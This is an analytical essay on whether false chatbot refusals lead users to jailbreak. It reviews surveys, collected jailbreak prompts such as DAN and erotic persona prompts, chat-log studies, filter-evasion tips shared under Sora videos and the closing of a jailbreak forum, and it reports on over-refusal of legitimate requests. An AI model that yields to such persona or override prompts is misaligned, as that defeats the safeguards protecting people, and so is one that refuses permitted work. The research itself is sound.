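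An error may be a technical fault, and "I can't" may be literally true. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* found such replies in 62.9% of the conversations where programmers wanted something other than text, such as an image. A person who kept asking until a picture appeared could count as a jailbreaker in the British survey. The first question gave the example of a chatbot that says it is "not allowed" to answer, which should have discouraged some people from counting such cases, but clearly not all.

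The question about getting round a refusal is just as broad, since even someone who only sent the same message again could answer yes. Counting only jailbreaks in the narrower sense would lower the 28% figure, perhaps by a lot. Other errors would make the figure too low. The survey missed people who jailbreak without waiting for a refusal, and some respondents may have forgotten an attempt or preferred not to admit it, even anonymously. Since the size of these errors is unknown, 28% is best read as the share of regular users who had tried to get round a refusal by any means, not the share who had used a jailbreak prompt.

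### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No other known English-language survey asks ordinary users how often they try to get around refusals, or why. A few newer surveys ask about refusals or frustration, but not both.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* includes a small survey in which 66.3% of 95 respondents reported a refusal of a legitimate request. That is much higher than the 42% of British users who had met any refusal, which is odd because refusals of legitimate requests are only some of all refusals. The paper doesn't describe how respondents were recruited, and they may well have been heavier users.

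The same respondents considered seven requests that could be innocent or malicious, and disagreed about most of them. About half thought a chatbot should explain common gaslighting tactics to someone who fears being manipulated, while 12.6% leaned towards refusing. When a parent wanted a list of pornographic websites to block, 72.6% leaned towards refusing. That parent would probably report the refusal as a false one, so a survey that only asks people whether their own request was legitimate will count some refusals as false that other users would defend.

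Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports a survey of 500 US adults who had used language models, conducted over three days in January 2025. The results were weighted to represent such users nationally. About half the sample (261 people) answered a question on whether they had ever "felt frustrated or confused" when using one. Some 35% had, but only 6% had felt that way a lot of times and 11% sometimes. The margin of error is plus or minus seven percentage points.

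The question combines frustration with confusion and does not identify a cause. People also get frustrated when a chatbot invents facts, forgets instructions or misunderstands them, so refusals can account for only part of the 35%. In Britain, 42% of weekly users had met a refusal. The American group differed in that it included many people who used chatbots less than weekly. Still, the figures make it plausible that many refusals cause no lasting annoyance.

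Other answers in the American survey suggest how users see the chatbot's manner. Some 43% felt that the model they used most acted as if it made moral judgements at least a small amount of the time. Only 9% of the half who were asked said it was ever brusque or abrasive. A quarter were dissatisfied with its "care in following human ethics", but they may have found it either too lax or too prim.

The British survey is also the oldest of the three, and many people have started using chatbots since. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults were using chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2024. If use in Britain has grown similarly, many of today's users started after Grosse and Ebert's survey. These newcomers may be less interested in testing limits, or they may run into refusals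 that early users had learned to avoid.

### Questions that would measure frustration

A survey measuring frustration would need to ask all respondents about jailbreaking, including those who had never been refused. It should also ask separately whether they had sent the same message again, explained what they meant, pasted in a jailbreak prompt from elsewhere, or written one. Researchers could then distinguish persistence from jailbreaking, and people who use jailbreak prompts from those who write them.

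The survey would then ask people to describe their most recent refusal and, in their own words, what they had wanted. Independent raters could compare the request with the provider's rules to judge whether the refusal was justified. Leaving this judgement to the users would be risky, because they may be reacting largely to how the chatbot declined. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants rated different kinds of refusal. The way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgements of what it ought to do, while the intention behind the request accounted for 0.04%. The survey should therefore also ask whether the chatbot gave a reason, lectured them or offered part of an answer.

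Respondents would next rate how annoyed they were, from not at all to extremely, before answering questions about what they did afterwards. If the order were reversed, people who had jailbroken the chatbot might remember more annoyance to explain their behavior. The options for what they did afterwards should include giving up and switching to another service. If annoyed people jailbroke the chatbot more than calm people who had wanted similar things, that would be some evidence that frustration itself contributes to jailbreaking.

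It is best to ask about motives with open questions first, because any list steers the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes a large-scale way to do this. Interviewing software asked people a fixed set of questions about what they want and don't want from AI, and adapted its follow-up questions to their replies. Anthropic then used its Claude models to sort the interviews, and one interview could count under several concerns. In a study like this, people could bring up frustration with refusals without anyone suggesting it. They might be less frank about dodging a company's rules when that company is asking, so an independent body would be better placed to run the study. Respondents could then fill in a printed list with separate entries for being annoyed that the chatbot refused something harmless, wanting something they knew it forbade, and objecting to a company setting such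 limits at all.

Two further questions would help show whether fewer false refusals would reduce jailbreaking. The first is whether the person would have tried a jailbreak if the chatbot had answered the first time. People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, so the second should be about past behaviour: whether they have ever tried to get round a refusal when they had no use for the answer. Users who say no to both, and whose requests the raters judge harmless, are the most likely to stop jailbreaking if the chatbot helped them.

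## What collections of shared prompts show

Researchers have collected thousands of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. Unlike the makers' interviews, these prompts weren't written to impress a reporter. The writers usually spell out what they want the chatbot to do, but they had no need to explain why. Someone who asks for a character that swears may be tired of a prim chatbot or may just find swearing funny.

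### How Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts

Shen and colleagues collected their 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They searched about 170,000 posts on three Reddit forums and six Discord servers, and added prompts from three websites and two existing datasets. On two of the Reddit forums, they looked for jailbreak prompts in posts that users had tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". They treated everything on the third, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, as a candidate, and two of the researchers reviewed the Reddit texts by hand. Of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts, 425 came from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from the websites and two from the datasets. Most of the website prompts came from FlowGPT, where users publish prompts for others to try.

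As a check, three people sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones, and they agreed almost perfectly, so people can evidently recognise a jailbreak prompt. Although the paper's definition of a jailbreak prompt includes drawing out harmful content, the person who wrote one may not have wanted anything harmful. For example, a prompt that merely gave ChatGPT a rude personality could have carried the "Bypass & Personas" tag and been counted among the 1,405 jailbreak prompts.

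### What the prompts were for

Shen and colleagues then compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by how many single-character edits it would take to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm sorted the linked prompts into 131 groups. The paper calls these groups "communities", though they are groups of similar texts rather than people. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups over 42 days. For the 11 larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days.

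The paper names the 11 larger families mostly after how the prompts work, but its descriptions also show much about what people wanted. The earliest and most widespread family contains DAN and its close variants. These prompts create a general-purpose character with no rules and leave the request open, as do several other families. They indicate the least about motive because the user can then ask for anything.

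The most typical DAN text gives surprisingly tame examples of what the character can do: give the date and time, pretend to browse the internet, predict the future and present unverified information. The text also states that DAN can ignore OpenAI's content policy, but most of the examples are things ChatGPT couldn't do or was too cautious to try. Mark Riedl's basketball forecast is a similar example. This suggests that the early DAN prompts were partly a response to how often ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, which was sometimes true.

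Fiction was another common purpose. When the researchers mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreak prompts were close to regular prompts for games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. Two of the larger families of jailbreak prompts appeared only on FlowGPT, and their most distinctive words include "explicit", "rpg" (role-playing game) and "player". At least one of these families was plainly sexual. In a test, a prompt from that family led ChatGPT to refuse a harmless request for campaign emails, saying its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires".

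Some families of prompts were mainly about tone or opinion. One told the chatbot to swear in every sentence, and another had a second character contradict ChatGPT's ordinary answer. Prompts in another family asked for unethical or amoral responses. When the researchers asked about joint pain using one of the swearing prompts, the chatbot recommended painkillers and, if those didn't work, chopping off the arms. People probably used that prompt because they found it funny or preferred even a foul-mouthed chatbot to a polite one, rather than to get better medical advice.

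The paper doesn't report what share of the 1,405 prompts served each purpose. It measures how well they worked on 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy disallowed, but GPT-4 wrote the test questions, so the results show what the prompts could get models to answer, not what people used them for. Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying, 77% of those about pornography and 5% of those about illegal activity. The pornography questions may have been milder than what users typed.

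### Who posts them

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 (78.7%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Shen and colleagues infer that most people who share jailbreak prompts are amateurs.

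The figures only partly support the idea that a few enthusiasts supply jailbreak prompts to a crowd of occasional, annoyed users. The 28 persistent accounts together shared about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total, while accounts that posted once shared 45%, so enthusiasts didn't write most of the prompts. Anyone who posts even one prompt is also a supplier. The annoyed users would mostly be people who copy prompts without posting any, and a collection of posts can't include them.

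The persistent accounts may have had influence beyond their 18% share. Most small families of prompts soon disappeared, but those that worked probably spread to other platforms and inspired variants. If the persistent accounts wrote many of the successful ones, a few people could have supplied most of the prompts others used. The paper doesn't identify who wrote the popular prompts.

Someone who posted only one jailbreak prompt could also have used it every evening. Accounts that first posted in November 2023 had little time to post again before the collection ended, and somebody who opened a new account would probably count as two people. It would help to know what share of accounts that posted regular prompts posted only one. If that share is also close to 80%, the pattern reflects how people use such websites and has little to do with jailbreaking.

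The discussions about the prompts are slightly more informative. Commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked. On Discord, some users asked others not to share prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Keeping a prompt secret wins few upvotes but helps keep it working, so these users probably cared about what the prompt gave them, or enjoyed belonging to a small circle that had it.

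From September 2023, websites contributed more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues observed that users had begun to publish jailbreak prompts packaged with a model as a kind of service, and were using Reddit and Discord more for promotion. A casual visitor no longer had to understand or even copy the prompt. This is a better fit than the counts of posters for the idea that enthusiasts supply occasional users, but the visitors could just as easily have come for erotica as out of annoyance with refusals.

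### What the vocabulary shows

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) extracted keywords from jailbreak prompts using KeyBERT, a program that picks out the words closest in meaning to a text as a whole. The most frequent was "chatgpt" (237 times), which is also common in regular prompts. "OpenAI" (107) was more typical of jailbreak prompts. The list also includes "ethics" (44), "guidelines" (32), "profanity" (28) and "morality" (25).

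Of the 1,483 jailbreak prompts in the study's sources, 1,405 came from Shen and colleagues' collection, so this result does not independently confirm their findings. If KeyBERT counted a word no more than once per prompt, "openai" was a keyword in at most about 7% of the prompts. Other prompts may mention OpenAI without KeyBERT choosing the name as a keyword.

Words like "OpenAI" and "ethics" would probably appear both in prompts from people who resent OpenAI's moralising and in prompts from anyone who wants a chatbot to set aside OpenAI's rules, because they have to say which rules they mean. Hawkins and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that the company's name may reflect discussion of the policy to be overridden. "Profanity" has a simpler explanation, since many prompts ask for it. Copying also inflates the counts. If 30 people repost DAN with small changes, they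 add 30 mentions of OpenAI, although only the original author chose to name the company.

Hawkins and colleagues also sorted prompts by their rhetoric. In their labelled set, 112 prompts had the chatbot play a character, while only ten gave it a moral argument for breaking its rules. A complaint about a harmful or pointless refusal would fit best among those ten. Even there it might not be sincere, because the people writing the prompts were trying to persuade a chatbot and would have used whatever argument worked.

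### What people asked for in chat logs

Chat logs can show what people requested once a jailbreak prompt was in place. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe the log of just over a million conversations with ChatGPT models that Deshmukh and colleagues later used to study story requests. It runs from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many of the jailbreak prompts in it were exact copies of texts circulating online. They counted how often people used the seven most prominent, and how often one of two automatic tools flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. Grouped by name, the results are:

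| Jailbreak prompt | Times used | Users | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
| Three with erotic names | 6,470 | up to 593 | 62–68% |
| Three others | 1,038 | up to 173 | 38–71% |

(The totals for users are upper limits because one person may have tried several prompts.)

The three erotic prompts account for about two thirds of all uses, but DAN had by far the most users of any single prompt. People used DAN four or five times on average, compared with 18 times for the most popular erotic prompt. Sexual content therefore accounts for most of the jailbreaking in this count, but not necessarily for most of the people doing it. The most popular erotic prompt also included an instruction to leave out moral warnings. Its author may have been sick of lectures, or may have learned that a chatbot tends to refuse after it starts with a warning.

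Zhao and colleagues call the last column a success rate, and by that measure DAN usually failed. But if someone used DAN to get a joke or a basketball forecast, neither tool would flag the reply, so the jailbreak would count as a failure even though it gave the user what they wanted. The 16% could mean that ChatGPT had become resistant to DAN or that DAN's users mostly asked for harmless things.

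At most 1,297 of the log's 204,736 users (0.6%) tried any of the seven prompts. By contrast, 28% of regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to get around a refusal in some way, so ready-made jailbreak prompts are probably a small part of what ordinary users do after a refusal.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of them, about 5%. Sexual content appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations, harassment in 39%, violence in 17%, hate in 7% and self-harm in 2%, with some conversations in several categories. To compare seven models, Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged a reply. Sexual content seems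 to make up about 83% of the successes.

This definition counts a blunt request for an erotic story as a jailbreak attempt, even if the model readily writes the story, but excludes the use of DAN to ask about basketball. The method also misses many dangerous requests, because people can ask about malware or fraud politely and neither topic is among the five reported categories.

A smaller study suggests the mismatch is large. For *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), four researchers labelled messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. Software first set aside the messages that were almost certainly harmless. Of 10,166 messages, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, which the researchers defined as toxic messages meant to trick the chatbot with seemingly harmless text. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 10.5% of the jailbreaks in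 their test. If it did as badly on the million conversations, most of the "attempts" it counted were plain requests, and it missed most of the real jailbreaks.

Three quarters of the toxic messages that Lin and colleagues found were not jailbreaks, so most people who wanted something toxic asked for it directly. The researchers looked only at the first message of each conversation, so the jailbreaks they found were all in opening messages. That agrees with what Deshmukh and colleagues found in chains of story prompts. Vicuna had no dedicated safety training, according to Zheng and colleagues, so some of these users might have got their answer without a jailbreak. They may have learned to expect refusals from ChatGPT, or come across a jailbreak prompt and wanted to try it.

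The tool flagged users' messages in 2.8% of conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, which almost never produced flagged replies, and in 23% of those with Vicuna-33B, which nearly always did when users sent such messages. People seem to have taken these requests to models that would answer them. If frustration with refusals had led people to jailbreak, the stricter model should have had the higher rate. This is weak evidence about jailbreaking, though, because the tool mostly measures explicit language. The count also includes duplicates, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the conversations.

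In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled both large logs with four other collections. They labelled about 110,000 of 2.2 million conversations as jailbreaks because the user's wording was toxic, and ignored intent because they considered it too hard to measure. By most measures, these conversations were no more complex than ordinary ones. This is consistent with jailbreaking being a pastime for amateurs, but also with the label having caught people who were merely swearing at chatbots. In WildChat, replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update, but users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, so users evidently kept asking even when they got less of what they asked for.

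None of these studies reports how many people used a jailbreak prompt for a harmless request. Researchers who searched for toxic content would have missed such requests, and we can learn little about the novelist or the basketball fan from the large share of that content that was sexual. The logs also come from unusual places. Visitors to both websites could chat without an account, and people had shared links to WildChat on Reddit forums. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a paper on finding new jailbreak prompts in such logs, notes that people typically attempt jailbreaks more often on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones.

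### Collections from 2025 and 2026

Newer collections are larger or more up to date, but they are mostly meant for measuring security. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub and Twitter between January and May 2025 and collected 198 ways of getting past chatbots' safeguards. They found that psychological manipulation worked much better than technical tricks. Their software searched posts for security terms, and a language model then rated each post's relevance to security, so a post from a frustrated user, such as a novelist, would have had little chance of being included. *SoK* (2025) pools 445,752 jailbreak prompts from research datasets and published attack methods. It is useful for testing defences, but researchers can learn almost nothing from it about what ordinary users want.

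WildChat has also grown, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a version that runs to July 2025 and has about 2.5 million conversations after cleaning. Researchers could repeat the count of copied jailbreak prompts on this version to see whether people still use them with newer models. They would need to count people carefully, because WildChat identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, which accounted for 677,000 conversations. The earlier figures for DAN and the erotic prompts also rely on IP addresses, so some of the returning "users" may each have been several people.

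### What came before the prompt

A jailbreak prompt often shows what its author wanted, but it seldom shows whether the author wrote it after a false refusal. Someone who pasted DAN into ChatGPT may also have had different experiences with refusals from the person who wrote it. Logs show the order of messages within a conversation, but not refusals in earlier conversations or on other websites.

Sometimes the jailbreak prompt itself causes the refusal. When Shen and colleagues tried old jailbreak prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, many no longer worked, and the model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of these prompts. Someone who habitually pasted in DAN before harmless questions would have been refused repeatedly and could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT had become absurdly strict, even though it would have answered the same questions without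 DAN.

Researchers could learn more from the existing logs by reading the requests that follow known jailbreak prompts, comparing them with the provider's rules at the time, and resending them without the jailbreak to the same version of the model. If the model answers, the user didn't need a jailbreak for that request. If it refuses something its provider allows, the user was probably getting around a false refusal, whether or not they had encountered it before. The share of requests falsely refused would be a rough upper limit on how much of this jailbreaking could disappear if companies corrected those refusals, at least among people who use well-known prompts. This would be easier with recent conversations because many older models are no longer available.

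## How complaints about refusals become shared workarounds

Some people complain about refusals in public, which could turn individual annoyance into a shared habit of working around them. One user posts the refusal, others reply that the same thing happened to them, and somebody suggests a workaround. The provider then blocks the workaround, and the complaints begin again. If this cycle is what keeps jailbreaking communities active, fewer false refusals would reduce their activity.

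Parts of the cycle were visible in early 2023 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot. According to *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, a Garbage Day newsletter item from days after DAN 5.0 appeared, the forum had become a crowdsourced effort to make ChatGPT do things it shouldn't. One member asked for a dirty joke and got a refusal that cited OpenAI's policies. The member then asked DAN, got a pun about a tomato and salad dressing, and shared both replies in one post. The member may have wanted to show off DAN more than to complain.

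The claim that OpenAI responded to such posts is mostly an inference. Garbage Day reports that members were "increasingly paranoid" about OpenAI watching the forum and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top. DAN kept breaking, but updates OpenAI made for other reasons could also have caused that.

### Comments on Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video app, turns written descriptions into videos that users can post, comment on and remix. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) studied comments on these videos. (Shen, Chen and colleagues, who collected jailbreak prompts, are a different team.) Shen, Bhatta and colleagues chose 41 videos with at least ten comments each and analysed 254 comments in English, excluding very short ones. The videos must have had at least 410 comments in total, so the team left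 out more than a third. Excluding short comments is a limitation, because a person who confirms someone else's complaint may write only two words.

Two of the researchers labelled comments as they collected them, and used early patterns to choose which comments to look at next. They stopped when new comments no longer added any themes, and the whole team discussed the results until everyone agreed. They also used ChatGPT to brainstorm about the data. Most of their findings are unrelated to refusals. Commenters admired the way water moved, asked for one another's prompts, accused one another of stealing them, and wondered whether other commenters were bots. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how many people complained about moderation.

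It quotes nine different complaints, one of them twice in slightly different words. Two users said that Sora had blocked something harmless, including one who had tried to make an "innocent video". Six objected to how the system worked. They asked why Sora had flagged a video, or said that the rules kept changing, that Sora rejected what it had allowed the day before, or that users had no way to appeal. The remaining user wanted no more content violations.

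Shen, Bhatta and colleagues conclude that many users objected to the opacity of moderation rather than to moderation itself, and wanted "consistency, explanation, and control, not anarchy." The complaints in the paper fit this, but the researchers chose which ones to quote, and a user who asks for an explanation may also dislike the rule once they hear it. If the conclusion is right, correcting false refusals would remove only part of the annoyance, because a user who gets a justified but unexplained refusal can't tell it from a false one and may be just as angry.

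Unexplained refusals may also lead people to look for workarounds. When users don't know why a filter blocked a request, the obvious way to find out is to change a few words and try again. Even users who do this in good faith learn something about where the filter fails, and can pass it on. Explanations would spare honest users the guessing, but precise ones would also help dishonest users work out what to disguise, which is presumably one reason providers keep them vague.

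Commenters shared ways to reword or disguise a request to get it past the filter, and Shen, Bhatta and colleagues observe that users treated restrictions as "puzzles to be solved". Alex Albert, who ran a website of jailbreak prompts, talked about refusals in almost the same way. This attitude is slightly at odds with the idea that users mainly wanted clearer rules, since users can treat a clear rule as a puzzle too.

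The tips don't clearly address the complaints either. Of the eight tips the paper quotes, three were for making videos of *Family Guy* characters, one was for showing blood, and four named no subject. Sora's moderation is meant to block copyrighted material, so a refusal to animate *Family Guy* was probably justified under OpenAI's rules, even if the request seemed innocent to a fan. The user with the "innocent video" may have wanted a *Family Guy* video. The paper presents the comments individually and doesn't reconstruct the threads, so it can't show whether anyone offered a tip in reply to a complaint, or whether anyone who complained later used one. The complaints and tips were observed, but the connection between them, which the cycle depends on, is an inference.

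Users in the same comment sections also expressed a good deal of moral disapproval. They told others to stop using celebrities' faces without consent, to respect the dead, and not to make people say things they had never said. One pointed out that a video broke the app's guidelines. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues take this to mean that users can resist the company's rules and enforce their own at the same time. They don't report whether the same accounts did both, so some commenters may have supported the rules while others evaded them.

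Still, users may share a sense of where to draw the line. All of the quoted disapproval concerned real people, and none of the quoted tips did. Many users may see little wrong with getting a cartoon character past the filter but object strongly to doing the same with a dead actor. These users accept that a video generator should refuse some requests, but they want to decide which ones, so a company could satisfy them only by drawing the line where they do.

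### Humour, craft and opposition to the company

Members also get things from jailbreaking communities that have little to do with any particular refusal. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, reads jailbreak prompts much as a critic would read short stories. He took them from two collections where users could rank the entries, which formed "something like a canon", and picked vivid examples of typical features. He didn't interview anyone, so the article is one scholar's interpretation of the texts. He writes that people who enjoy defying the default settings are the largest group that benefits from jailbreaks, ahead of criminals and security engineers, but he takes this from another author and gives no figures.

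Keturakis seems to share the enjoyment. He reports that in March 2024 a jailbreak written to his own recipe got ChatGPT to describe a virus that would cause mice to turn people into pencils. "Stupid?" he asks, and answers that what matters is that users have regained the right to behave unpredictably. He wanted the absurdity for its own sake, as did many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, and no false refusal was keeping him from something he needed.

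People also put a lot of work into these texts. An average jailbreak prompt is about 250 words long, and Keturakis cites reports from security companies that the length of jailbreaks nearly doubled in two years as safeguards improved. Some prompts have a plot. In one of the most elaborate, the chatbot was free and loved by everyone until OpenAI changed its settings, and the user arrives to put things right. Rankings give people who write such stories an audience and a chance to compete with other writers.

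Keturakis compares these stories to conspiracy theories because the narrator knows everything, the telling is fast and dramatic, and somebody powerful has wronged the innocent. He also notes that the liberated chatbot is still not free, since it must now obey the user without question. Whoever wrote such a prompt may have made OpenAI the villain only because the story worked on the model. If the hostility is real, it is aimed at the company's control over the chatbot. The plot as he retells it includes no refused recipe or love scene, and fewer false refusals would not change OpenAI's role as the villain.

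On r/ChatGPT, opposition to the company sometimes took the form of suspicion. Garbage Day calls censorship the "simplest reason" for jailbreaking, but also describes AI enthusiasts who had begun to look for objective truth in ChatGPT's answers and hoped a jailbreak would reveal it. An unfiltered character is also more likely to make things up, so users were trying to find a version of DAN that was neither filtered nor prone to making things up.

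A similar suspicion spread on Twitter that week, after a reporter asked ChatGPT whether it would be morally permissible to say a racial slur to disarm a nuclear bomb. ChatGPT said it would not. Screenshots went viral, and Elon Musk replied, "concerning". People were angry about ChatGPT's opinion, not a refusal, so nobody needed a workaround. Complaints like this can bring new members to a jailbreaking forum, but OpenAI could still attract them even if ChatGPT answered every harmless request.

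### Writers of erotica and other fiction

People who want erotica probably have the most refusals to complain about. *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography* (Döring, Le and Miller, 2025) is the nearest thing to a study of their discussions, though it covers sound and images as well as text. The researchers collected 390 posts from more than 150 Reddit forums in August 2024 and coded them by hand, with high agreement between coders. About 60% of the posts discussed how people produce such material, and 13% discussed using it.

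Those figures are consistent with a culture of sharing know-how, but they don't measure frustration. The researchers organised the posts by production, content, use, effects and ethics. The posts ranged from enthusiasm to outrage about deepfakes, which are fake images of real people. A post about production could be a request for help with a filter, an advertisement for a tool or a warning about one.

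A refused user can also go elsewhere. Döring and colleagues describe a separate market of "uncensored" tools, including websites that generate pornographic stories, and people with the skill can run a model on their own computer. A writer who moves to one of these no longer needs jailbreaks and will probably stop posting about them. Those who remain may prefer ChatGPT's prose, may not want an account on a pornography website, or may enjoy trying to get past refusals. The forums are therefore a poor guide to how many people refusals have annoyed. Many people still stayed, judging by how often erotic jailbreak prompts appeared in WildChat.

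Communities that make deepfake pornography offer a rough comparison, because the specialised tools they use generally allow what mainstream chatbots refuse. Döring and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, list the members' motives as entertainment, sexual gratification, technical experimentation, misogyny, and a desire for status or the community's approval. People who jailbreak chatbots share several of these motives. Evidently, such motives can keep a community trading techniques for years even if its members don't regularly encounter refusals to complain about.

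Writers of other fiction are harder to find. A novelist whose murder scene is blocked could reasonably call it a false refusal, but may never think of taking it to a jailbreaking forum. They could ask other writers for help or write the scene themselves.

### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the community had over 229,000 users, about 18 times the 12,800 members that Shen, Chen and colleagues noted in 2023. Visitors found only a notice that the community had violated Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit, according to PiunikaWeb. According to a post on X, the community had received no warning.

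The rule is an odd fit, because people wrote these prompts to interfere with ChatGPT, not with Reddit. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might have threatened Reddit's agreements to share data with companies such as OpenAI, but offers no evidence for it.

There is another possible explanation for the ban. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, summarises a WIRED investigation into a Reddit thread where users exchanged prompts for undressing women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody did. After WIRED alerted Reddit, its safety team removed the request and the image. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media" and that Reddit had banned the forum that hosted the thread. Mwende doesn't name the forum, but given the report's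 date of 24 December, it may well have been r/ChatGPTJailbreak. If so, abuse of real women probably contributed to the ban more than jailbreaking in general did.

Frustration had little to do with that thread. According to its title, making such images with Google's Gemini was "so easy", and WIRED found in its own tests that basic requests could work. Users were trading techniques for something that both Google and OpenAI forbid for good reason, so any refusal they met would have been justified. In the exchange WIRED described, they showed none of the concern for real people's consent that appeared under the Sora videos, which suggests that norms differ a lot between communities.

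At about the same time, X summarised changes to its terms in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 16 December. It said that users were responsible for their prompts and the outputs they obtained, and announced further prohibitions on interfering with its services. The summary doesn't mention jailbreaking, but CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a new clause in the terms that counts attempts to bypass the platform's controls through jailbreaking, "prompt engineering" or injection as misuse. The comparable list in the 2024 terms had no such wording. The new terms took effect on 15 January 2026, and users who break them could lose their accounts.

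The two changes had different targets. Reddit closed a forum where people discussed how to jailbreak other companies' chatbots. X prohibited attempts to get around its own controls, which would include those on its chatbot, Grok. Someone who posts a ChatGPT jailbreak on X doesn't obviously break the new clause, though X might read it more broadly. Despite these differences, PiunikaWeb thought the changes looked like a coordinated effort by the big platforms. Neither company has said anything to support this.

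PiunikaWeb reported that within hours of the ban, displaced users were filling Discord servers and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. It was far too early to tell how many of the 229,000 would follow. Döring and colleagues recount that when Reddit banned r/deepfakes in 2018, its members moved to other platforms and set up their own websites, and people kept discussing the subject elsewhere on Reddit.

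### Enthusiasts and visitors

A forum's size doesn't show why its members joined. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described the people probing AI tools as a "small but growing number" that included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors. Even after two and a half years of growth, most of the 229,000 members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak probably didn't write prompts. Many must have come to read or copy them, and some of those had surely just met a refusal. Others came for the jokes or the pornography. People rarely leave a forum once they have what they came for, so the membership also includes visitors who lost interest long ago.

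The migrations suggest that enthusiasts sustain the culture. People who enjoy the company and the contest have more reason to follow a group from Reddit to a private server and then to the next one than someone who wants a single answer. The prompts also suggest this, because a person with one blocked request doesn't need a 250-word story about a chatbot's liberation or a ranking of such stories. On this view, frustrated users add to the audience and the votes, but the exchange of prompts would continue without most of them.

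The Sora comments are the best evidence that jailbreaking culture may, in this case, not need enthusiasts. They appeared under ordinary videos rather than in a space set up for jailbreaking, and the people who gave tips needed no special skill. A tip for getting past Sora's filter fits into one sentence, so an annoyed user can find one by accident and pass it on to another.

Frustrated users therefore seem to depend more on enthusiasts when safeguards are harder to beat. When a small change of wording is enough, frustrated users can help one another. As companies improve their safeguards, workarounds take more time and knowledge, and a smaller group of devoted people has to supply them. Closing a public forum then matters more to visitors than to regulars. Some regulars had already wanted to keep their prompts on Discord, away from providers. The regulars still have those servers, but a student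 who searches Reddit after a silly refusal finds a ban notice.

The two groups may also overlap. A person can join a community angry about a blocked story, find that getting around the filter is more fun than the story, and stay to answer other people's questions. Some of the enthusiasts would then have joined out of frustration, even if it no longer motivates them. If a company corrected its false refusals, such a community would change little at first, because existing members would still enjoy getting around filters, but fewer new members would replace those who got bored.

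## Theory and experiments on blocked requests

When someone tries to jailbreak a chatbot just after it refused them, the refusal may have caused the attempt, or the person may have been about to try anyway. A refusal could cause an attempt in two main ways. One is reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that a person feels someone has taken away. The other is that people work around obstacles to something they still want, whether or not the obstacles annoy them. If reactance is the cause, companies could prevent some jailbreaks by refusing more tactfully, but if people are only working around an obstacle, tact will make little difference unless they also get an answer.

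### Reactance

Jack Brehm, an American psychologist, set out the theory of reactance in 1966. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, an article about environmental appeals, describes it as a sequence in which a person has a freedom, something threatens it, the threat produces reactance, and the person tries to restore the freedom.

A freedom here means something specific that people believe they can do, so a ban takes nothing from anyone who never believed they could do it. Tightening a policy should therefore provoke more reactance than having a strict policy from the start. If a chatbot wrote love scenes for a novelist last week and refuses them today, the novelist has lost a freedom. A new user who assumes that chatbots don't write love scenes gets the same refusal but loses no freedom. Some commenters under Sora videos complained that the app rejected what it had allowed the day before.

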